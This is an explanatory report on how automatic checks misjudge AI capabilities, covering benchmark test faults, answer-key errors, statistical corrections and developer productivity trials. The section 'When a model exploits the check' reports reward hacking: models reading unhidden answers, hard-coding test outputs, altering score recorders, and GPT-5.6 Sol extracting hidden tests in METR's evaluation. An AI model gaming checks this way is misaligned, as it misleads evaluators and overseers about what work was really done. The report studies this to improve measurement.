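Kirgis and colleagues list further caveats. They studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The instructions required a paper, which may have pushed the agents to write up negative results instead of admitting failure. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the agent software had caused the mistakes, they repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, Codex.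 It made most of the same mistakes, although it did find a dataset with real changes in it.

A better test would keep the question the same. One group of agents could work on the detector with a hidden scored dataset and another group without it. The same experts could then review both sets of papers without knowing which group wrote each one.

Even expert review has limits as a standard. Nguyen and Africa could recognise the faults because they knew the questions so well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that neither people nor agents will notice systematic errors in some alignment research, so a convincing result could create false confidence. Reviewers would then accept flawed work, and the acceptance rate would be too high.

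### Progress that a pass mark hides

Two rejections in 2026 also don't show whether models are improving at open-ended research. People who try each new model on such work and find the results unusable every time may conclude that the models aren't improving. A small experiment illustrates how that conclusion could be wrong.

A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. In the experiment, a small neural network has to identify the digit in an image from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each debater plans its moves with a search program, much like a chess computer.

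The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts. Under pass-or-fail grading, almost every attempt by models before GPT-5 failed, while most attempts from GPT-5 onward succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not the rest, o1 built a genuine search in one of its attempts, and GPT-4.1 and o3 got most things right but made subtle errors.

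A simple calculation shows why steady progress can look sudden. If an attempt meets each requirement independently with probability *q*, it meets all 14 with probability *q*^14:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 99% | 87% |

Someone who saw only passes and failures would barely notice the improvement from 60% to 80%, but the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% would look to them like a breakthrough.

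A series of failures is therefore weak evidence that models are not improving. This also applies to METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful. Kirgis and colleagues saw differences in quality among papers that failed. In pilot runs with reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. With reasoning turned on, it wrote better papers, but they still failed.

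The reproduction also suggests that a task can seem impossible to check because the attempts are so bad. The earliest models wrote code so far from correct that there would have been little to grade, and training gets no signal when every attempt earns the same reward. Once models could write partly working code, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones.

However, the experiment does not show that models are improving at work that is hard to check. It covers one task, with three attempts per model. The original paper had been public since 2018, so models may have learned about its experiment in training. The task is also mostly programming, which developers train models to do. Above all, the researcher could write the list because a correct version already existed. Nobody could have written a comparable list for the personality question until someone had answered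 it well.

A higher count also doesn't always mean more useful work. One of the later models' subtle errors was a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Code with that error could meet nearly every requirement and still be worthless as a test of debate. The count might help a forecaster see that success is getting closer, but someone who needs the result today would be right to reject the code.

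For open questions, the nearest equivalent is a reviewer's graded score. The NeurIPS authors rated quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Repeated studies with newer models could therefore detect progress before any paper is accepted. These studies would need many papers because reviewers' scores are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, half of the variation in scores was subjective. Each round would also need new questions, because an agent can look up the answer once the human paper is public, as the paper on personality now is.

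## When the check itself is wrong or is exploited

In most of the cases so far, the automatic check was more lenient than human reviewers, so the score came out too high. But a check can also reject good work, for example when a test requires a detail that the instructions never mentioned or the answer key contains the wrong number. Whether the final score is too high or too low depends on both the check and how good the model is.

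### One check can err in both directions

Let *q* be the share of a model's attempts that really are acceptable, *f* the share of those acceptable attempts that the check rejects, and *p* the share of unacceptable attempts that it accepts. (The letters *f*, *p* and *q* had other meanings in earlier equations.) The automatic pass rate is then

a = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)p

The first term is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes. Subtracting *q* from both sides gives the error in the score:

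a − q = (1 − q)p − qf

Take an invented check that rejects 10% of good work and accepts 30% of bad work:

| True acceptance rate | Automatic score | Error in the score | Share of recorded failures that are false fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 points | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points | 12.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 30% |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points | 56% |

The check overstates the ability of weak models because they produce a lot of bad work that it can wrongly accept. It understates the ability of the strongest models because nearly all their work is good, so most of its mistakes are rejections. If the check accepts a fraction p of bad work and rejects a fraction f of good work, the error changes from overstatement to understatement when the true share of good work passes p/(p + f), which is 75% here.

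The same check also makes progress look slower. A real improvement from 50% to 90% raises the score by 24 points, because each point of real improvement adds only 1 − f − p, or 0.6, points to the score. Even a perfect model would score only 90%. A forecaster who saw scores level off just below 90% might conclude that models had stopped improving, when most of the remaining failures were grading errors.

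The rates *f* and *p* depend on the model being graded as well as on the check. A model that happens to choose the same function names as the original programmers will fail fewer overly strict tests, and a model that looks for loopholes will get more bad work accepted.

### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI curated SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

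The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

An example of the first kind comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for pylint's diagrams to show the data types that programmers write in their code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. A programmer who solved the problem without creating a function of that name would fail with an import error before any test ran. An example of the second kind comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models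 often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with and so the most likely to have unfair tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The other 362 may contain a few more unfair tests, but o3 consistently passed them, so they cannot be rejecting most correct repairs. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Three developers had reviewed every problem before it entered the benchmark, but this careful screening missed most of these faults.

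Choosing problems this way also hides false passes. If a test is so weak that o3 passes it every time, the problem is never audited. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark rejects some correct work, but not whether scores are too low overall.

Some models pass faulty problems, apparently from memory. If no model could, the 82 faulty problems would limit scores to 83.6%, not far above the level at which progress slowed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced that parameter. Its code was correct and rightly passed, but a model that had never seen Django's release notes could have failed with equally good code. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash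 to reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem texts. When tests are unfair in this way, differences between models' scores partly measure how much of the benchmark each model saw in training.

### A replacement with the same trouble

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

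Unlike the 59.4%, this figure applies to the whole set, but the detailed reviews did not cover the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The audit also recorded tests that are too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents' figure for this was 4.1%.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks not to be broken, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of these were probably false passes on lenient tests, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions omitted. Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct a score on SWE-bench Pro.

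### Why METR found only one false fail

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified seems to contradict METR's study of the same benchmark, in which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue. This is partly because the studies sampled different failures. METR included failures by models as weak as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas OpenAI audited problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 tries. A weak model's failure usually means that its code was wrong, but a faulty test becomes a more likely explanation when a strong model keeps failing.

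The last column of the table above shows how large this effect can be. With the same check, false fails make up 3% of recorded failures for a model that succeeds 20% of the time and 56% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. These figures are close to METR's 1 in 27 and OpenAI's 59.4%, but the check in the table is hypothetical and the match is partly luck.

The studies also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests or description were unfair, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. Maintainers might also reject a patch that failed an unfair test.

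A rough calculation suggests some disagreement remains. About 42% of the patches in METR's study failed the tests. If 16.4% of the problems were impossible to pass, they would account for 39% of the failures, or about 10 of the 27 issues. The maintainers accepted 40% of the patches that passed, and at that rate they would have found about four valid repairs among these 10. The chance of finding one or none would be about 6%. METR's result is therefore a little surprising but compatible with the audit. Its three projects may have fairer tests than the other nine, and neither of OpenAI's two worked examples comes from those three.

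### Errors in an answer key

Exact-answer grading has a simpler pattern of errors. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, requires a model to submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A wrong answer is very unlikely to match the stored one by chance, so *p* is close to zero and the formula reduces to a = q(1 − f). If the stored answer is wrong, the check rejects almost every correct solution.

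In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 135 of the original 350 problems and the removal of 12 more, 42% in total. Scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The formula predicts this if *f* is about the same for every model. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a model that could solve 30% of the problems would score 20%, and one that could solve 90% would score 60%. The order would be right, but the stronger model would lose 30 points and the weaker one 10.

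Epoch AI asked mathematicians to review a random sample of the FrontierMath problems a second time, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. Then, in May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second reviewers evidently missed many mistakes. When problems take a specialist hours or days, a low error rate from human review may mean only that the reviewers did not have time to solve the problems themselves.

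Some errors do affect models unequally. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the grader for one of the hardest problems had marked correct answers wrong. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers, only versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit. One problem is worth about two percentage points on this set, so the error made OpenAI's models look slightly worse relative to the others. A public sample problem also contained a mistake, and several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

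The effect of the corrections alone on any one model's score is hard to isolate. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by an AI consultancy, compares figures from several leaderboards and reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on the hardest tier. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier. Even if every correct answer to those 19 had been marked wrong, a model with a true rate of 72.5% should have scored about 45% on the old version. The remaining gap of about 10 points may come from chance or different test settings, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the errors.

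### Mis-scored agents and wider audits

Agents that operate websites and desktop programs can often reach a goal in several ways, so it is hard to write a check that recognises them all. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models labelled each failure. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

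The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 cases, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the check marked it as failed. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task requires the agent to show the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery. On WebArena, the check had rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 recorded failures. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts among 24 recorded failures from WorkArena, where the check inspects fields in a business database.

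The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, not the false-fail rate *f*. Suppose an agent has an official success rate of 40%. If 10.7% of its failures are really successes (16 out of 150), its true rate is 46.4%, and *f* is 6.4/46.4, or about 14%. This assumes that every recorded success is genuine, which Dong and colleagues could not check because they sampled only failures.

False fails of this size are too small an effect to explain why agents are so much weaker at computer use than at programming. With the usual β of 0.6, raising an agent's success rate from 40% to 46.4% lengthens its time horizon by about a third. But METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than in the other domains.

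A much broader audit used a language model as the auditor. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, files and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them:

| Domain | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
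| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

Mathematics and coding benchmarks, where a fixed rule can usually grade answers well, had the fewest faults. Safety benchmarks more often rely on LLM judges and rubrics, and grading was the largest source of their faults. If this pattern holds, extending benchmarks beyond mathematics and code would reduce the selection gap but make grading less reliable.

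The auditor also makes mistakes. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults. A version of the auditor that used Claude Opus 4.6 and also read records of agents' attempts found 14 of them, and 58% of its findings matched a fault on the maintainers' list. On a scientific benchmark, the auditor found 10 of 12 known faults, but only 41% of its findings matched a known fault. If these rates applied everywhere, the true share of faulty tasks would be roughly 13% to 22% instead of 25.7%. That range may be too low, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 11 findings that were not on the Terminal-Bench list and confirmed eight.

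Removing the tasks the auditor flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because if the auditor mistakes very hard tasks for impossible ones, removing them makes the benchmark easier. However, the audit independently flagged both worked examples from OpenAI's report.

People find other errors only by reading an agent's log, the record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from their own reading and from other groups' reports. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce published research results, overly strict limits on numerical answers had understated Claude Opus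 4.5's performance by 17%. Log readers also found cases where performance was overstated, such as when agents had found the answers to benchmark questions online.

Kirgis and Kapoor's team also examined logs from a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests. Faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered leading agents' scores by nearly 50% on a measure that requires success in all five attempts at a task. Such a measure magnifies small grading errors. If a check wrongly fails a random 10% of correct attempts, an agent that always does the task correctly will pass all five only 59% of the time.

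### When a model exploits the check

An ordinary false pass happens when a model tries to do the task and the check misses a fault in the result. Reward hacking produces another kind of false pass, in which the model passes without doing the task. It might find the expected answer in a file that the evaluator failed to hide, write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored results, or change the program that records the score. Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases of all three.

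RLVR can encourage this behaviour because it reinforces an attempt that passes the check by exploiting a loophole just as it reinforces one that solves the task. The model may then try similar exploits in an evaluation whose checks have similar weaknesses.

Reward hacking is especially damaging to comparisons between models because it can make *p* rise with ability. Suppose two models each do half of a benchmark's tasks properly, and the check is sound apart from some loopholes. The first model never uses the loopholes and scores 50%. The second uses them successfully on half the tasks it would otherwise fail, so it scores 75% even though it does no more useful work.

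Evaluators can close the loopholes they know about. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. But a more capable model may find a loophole that nobody anticipated. An evaluator who detects the cheating afterwards must decide how to score the attempt.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

That decision made a large difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden code that specified the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public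 model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling since 2023, that is about 20 months of progress.

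Each rule for scoring cheating attempts assumes something different about what the model could have done honestly. Counting them as failures is right if the question is whether somebody could use the submitted work, but it probably underestimates the model's ability, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it could have done properly. Counting them as successes treats obtaining the answer as equivalent to solving the problem, which is hard to defend as a measure of software engineering.

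Leaving out the cheating attempts is fair only if the model was equally likely to cheat on tasks it could do and on tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, so a figure of 71 hours depends heavily on extending the fitted curve.

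The usual rule also depends on METR's ability to detect cheating. If METR missed some cheating, the 11.3-hour figure could be too high even as an estimate of what the model can do honestly. METR adds that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the task instructions, so a different set-up might have produced different figures for the same model.

METR instead judged the model's ability from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The 11.3-hour figure fits that conclusion, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But some of the other scores also came from automatic checks, which may have loopholes of their own. Closing the known loopholes and rerunning the same tasks would be a more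 direct test, because a record of successful cheating does not show whether the model could have done the work.

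## How evaluators can correct or bound the overestimate

To estimate the grading gap, an evaluator needs the automatic scores for the whole benchmark and human grades for a random sample of the work. The selection gap is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains no data on the tasks it leaves out, but an evaluator can use simple arithmetic to calculate its maximum size.

### Reviewing a sample of passes and failures

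Suppose that a model attempts 500 tasks and passes the automatic check on 350 of them (70%). The evaluator picks 60 of the passes and 40 of the failures at random, and competent reviewers judge all 100 without knowing which passed. They accept 33 of the 60 passes (55%) and 2 of the 40 failures (5%). Weighting these rates by the shares of passes and failures in the whole benchmark gives the corrected acceptance rate:

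0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.40

The grading gap in this invented case is 30 points. The standard error combines the uncertainty from the two samples:

√(0.7² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 60 + 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 40) = 0.046

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 49%. At 15 minutes per review, the sample takes 25 hours to review, compared with 125 hours for the whole benchmark. An unweighted average of the 100 verdicts would be 35%, which is too low because failures make up 40% of the sample but only 30% of the benchmark.

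About 95% of the variance comes from the passes, where the reviewers' verdicts are split almost evenly. Reviewing 84 passes and 16 failures would narrow the margin of error from 9 points to 8. But an evaluator who suspects that the check rejects good work should still review plenty of failures, because if reviewers found 2 acceptable submissions among 40 failures, the true share could be from about 1% to 17%.

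Statisticians call this design double sampling. An error-prone method classifies every item, and an accurate one also classifies some of them. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) traces the design to papers by Tenenbein in 1970 and 1972, and applies related methods to an American farm survey. In 2007 the survey's estimate of the number of farms differed from the census by more than sampling error could explain. Until then, the statistical agency had assumed that its surveys misclassified nothing, much as readers of a benchmark score often assume that the tests are right.

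Prediction-powered inference is a newer method with similar logic. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the evaluator subtracts the average overcount in the reviewed sample from the automatic pass rate:

corrected rate = automatic pass rate − average of (automatic verdict − reviewer's verdict)

Each verdict counts as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The result is correct on average for any sample size, as long as the reviewed work is a random sample. In the example, after weighting for the extra failures, the result is again 70% minus 30 points, or 40%.

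Automatic scores add little when the check is this poor. A hundred random reviews alone would give a margin of 9.6 points. Combining them with 500 automatic scores by the formula above widens the margin to 10.4 points, because the automatic pass rate adds its own sampling noise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement called PPI++ that gives the automatic scores less weight when they are less informative. The best weight here is about 0.4, which reduces the margin to 8.7 points. With a better check, where reviewers accepted 90% of the passes, double sampling would reduce the margin from 9.4 points to under 7.

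All these methods correct the score towards the reviewers' verdicts, so any mistakes the reviewers make remain in the result. Evaluators can estimate those mistakes by mixing in human work known to be good and by having two people judge some of the same submissions. METR's study of maintainers did only the first.

### Why a correction may not fit the next model

Evaluators would save a lot of effort if they could review one model's work and apply the correction to the next model. An older formula, named after Rogan and Gladen, seems to allow this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores given by LLM judges:

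corrected rate = (automatic pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of acceptable work that the check passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it fails. In the example, sensitivity is about 96% and specificity is 47.5%, and the formula returns the correct value, 40%.

Now suppose that a newer model passes 80% of the tasks and nobody reviews its work. The corrected rate depends on what the evaluator assumes has stayed the same:

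| Assumed to stay the same | Corrected rate for the newer model |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept 55% of passes and 5% of failures | 45% |
| The grading gap is 30 points | 50% |
| The check passes 96% of good work and 52.5% of bad work | 63% |

All three assumptions fit the first model's data perfectly, so evaluators cannot tell from those data which one is right. A small new sample would help, because reviewers would accept about 33 of 60 passes under the first assumption and about 45 under the last.

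Fiedler studied this problem with LLM judges. He summarises a judge's quality by *J*, the formula's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error. If *J* is 0.2, a 2-point error in the measured pass rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

*J* can also differ between the models being judged. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In mathematics, the values were closer, 0.40 and 0.52. In the more difficult subject, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction did worse than no correction once the two *J* values differed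 by 0.3.

His results concern LLM judges and small models, but unit tests could cause the same problem. In METR's study, for example, a correction based on Anthropic's models would probably have overestimated GPT-5, whose code was lower quality. It is safer to review a fresh sample for every model that matters to the conclusion, and to reuse an old correction only after a small sample has shown that the error rates are similar.

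### Putting bounds on the selection gap

Suppose that programs can score 40% of the target work, and that reviewers accept 40% of the model's attempts at that part. If nobody has any information about the other 60%, the model might fail all of it or succeed at all of it:

lowest possible rate = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0 = 16%

highest possible rate = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 76%

These are known as Manski's bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who argued that researchers should first report what the data imply without further assumptions. The width of the range equals the share of unmeasured work. Testing more gradable tasks would make the 40% more precise but would not narrow the 60-point range.

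An evaluator who assumes that the unmeasured work is no easier for the model can lower the top of the range to 40%. The value of this assumption depends on how much of the work is gradable:

| Gradable share of target work | Nothing known about the rest | Rest assumed no easier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% to 52% | 32% to 40% |
| 40% | 16% to 76% | 16% to 40% |
| 10% | 4% to 94% | 4% to 40% |

Evaluators also need to measure what share of work can be graded automatically, for example by sampling jobs from a company's records and deciding whether somebody could write a reliable check for each one at reasonable cost. They must choose whether to count jobs, hours or pay, which can change the result. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate was about twice as high when measured by number of projects as when weighted by price.

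Sampling error widens the bounds. If the 40% comes from the reviewed sample described earlier, its interval is 31% to 49%, so the widest range becomes 12% to 80% and the top of the narrower range rises to 49%.

The GDPval results suggest that the assumption that unmeasured work is no easier for models is sometimes false, since models did fairly well there on tasks, most of which no fixed rule could score.

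People can test the assumption that AI succeeds less often on work that programs can't score by reviewing some of that work. Suppose they review 30 attempts and accept 6, or 20%. Combining this with the 40% success rate on the 40% of work that programs can score gives an overall estimate of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 28%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The 30 reviews narrow the range from 60 points to 18. The sample also supports the assumption, since the difference between the two success rates has an interval of roughly 3 to 37 points. The 30 attempts must be a random sample of the ungradable work. If the evaluator picks only jobs with tidy instructions, the estimate will again be too high.

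A crude check can lower the upper bound when full review is too expensive. If a program found clearly unusable files in 36% of the unmeasured work, roughly the share of incomplete deliverables on the Remote Labor Index, the model could have succeeded on at most 64% of that work, and the upper bound would fall from 76% to 54%. The new bound is valid even if the check passes some bad work, as long as it rejects no good work.

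### From a pass rate to a time horizon

Forecasters often work with time horizons, so a corrected pass rate may need converting. According to the logistic formula, if the success rate on tasks of a given length falls from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the horizon shortens by

[logit(*s*₁) − logit(*s*₂)] / β doublings

Here logit(*s*) is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), and β is again the slope. A fall from 60% to 30% is a difference of 1.25 in logits. With an assumed β of 0.6, the horizon halves 2.1 times, which makes it about 4.2 times shorter. The fall from 70% to 40% in the worked example gives the same factor, because the two pairs are symmetric about 50%. The example's interval of 31% to 49% corresponds to a horizon between 2.8 and 6.7 times shorter.

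The result depends heavily on the slope:

| β | Horizon shortens by a factor of | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 9 months |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 7 months |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 5 months |

With a shallower slope, a task must be much shorter to offset the same drop in success. An evaluator can calculate β from the published horizons at 50% and 80% success. If the 50% horizon is *k* times the 80% horizon, β equals 1.39/log₂ *k*. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six, which imply a β between about 0.54 and 0.69, and therefore a factor between 3.5 and 5.

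The effect on the horizon also depends on the starting success rate. A fall from 95% to 65% is again 30 points, but with a β of 0.6 it divides the horizon by nearly 15. An evaluator therefore should not convert an average gap, such as METR's 24 points, into a single factor and apply it to every model.

The conversion assumes that the pass rate from reviewers falls with task length at the same rate as the pass rate from automatic grading. This could easily be false, because long projects offer more opportunities for untidy code that no test catches. A better method is to have people review work at several task lengths and fit a new curve to their verdicts, but this needs a wider range of lengths than SWE-bench offers. When METR tried it on SWE-bench, the 95% interval for the difference between the doubling times from the two kinds of grading ran from −158 months to +2 months.

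Time horizons at high success rates are even harder to estimate. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains that the formula has only two parameters, so better results on tasks that a model rarely completes can lower its estimated 80% horizon. He thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If broken tasks kept every model below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

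### Trials with working programmers

A corrected pass rate is still a prediction about usefulness, which evaluators can also check by measuring whether people get more done with AI. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers chose and described the tasks in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

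The best models of the time could complete about 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the grading gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. In an invented example, a job takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Prompting a model and waiting for it takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes 15. If the result is unacceptable, the developer does the job by hand. With the 70% automatic pass rate from the worked example, the average job would take 25 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, a saving of 28%. With the corrected rate of 40%, it would take 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes, one minute longer than working by hand.

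But developers can often repair a draft. If each repair takes 30 minutes, the average at 40% acceptance falls back to 43 minutes. The same acceptance rate can therefore mean a large saving or none, depending on how long people spend checking and repairing. Kwa similarly says that time horizons cannot be turned into an estimate of research speedup without detailed records of how people spend their time when they work with AI.

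METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who had taken part before, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks with AI took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Developers who expected the most from AI increasingly refused to join a study that would forbid it on half their tasks. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR believes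 AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but says the new data are very weak evidence of how much more.

The trial therefore has its own selection gap, which probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Selecting gradable tasks may have the opposite effect. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks, which would give developers less room to choose.

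### More code, fewer releases

Companies' own records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

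Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate, from this comparison, is a factor of 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so the developers were not padding the count with trivial changes. The average effect of adoption was a 44% increase in newer repositories and a 12% increase, which was not statistically significant, in those created before 2022.

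The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. Human review became less common over the same period, which makes it harder to read these figures as evidence of a much smaller grading gap than METR found. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, which implies that roughly nine times as many went without human review as before. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

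A merge at this company therefore meant something different in 2026 than in 2024, and its merge rate is a poor substitute for holistic review. He and colleagues read the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they warn that this rate would miss incidents and code that is merely hard to maintain. The pattern extends beyond this company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research on public repositories in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest.

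A much larger study followed the effects from code to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, shrink at each stage of production:

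| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
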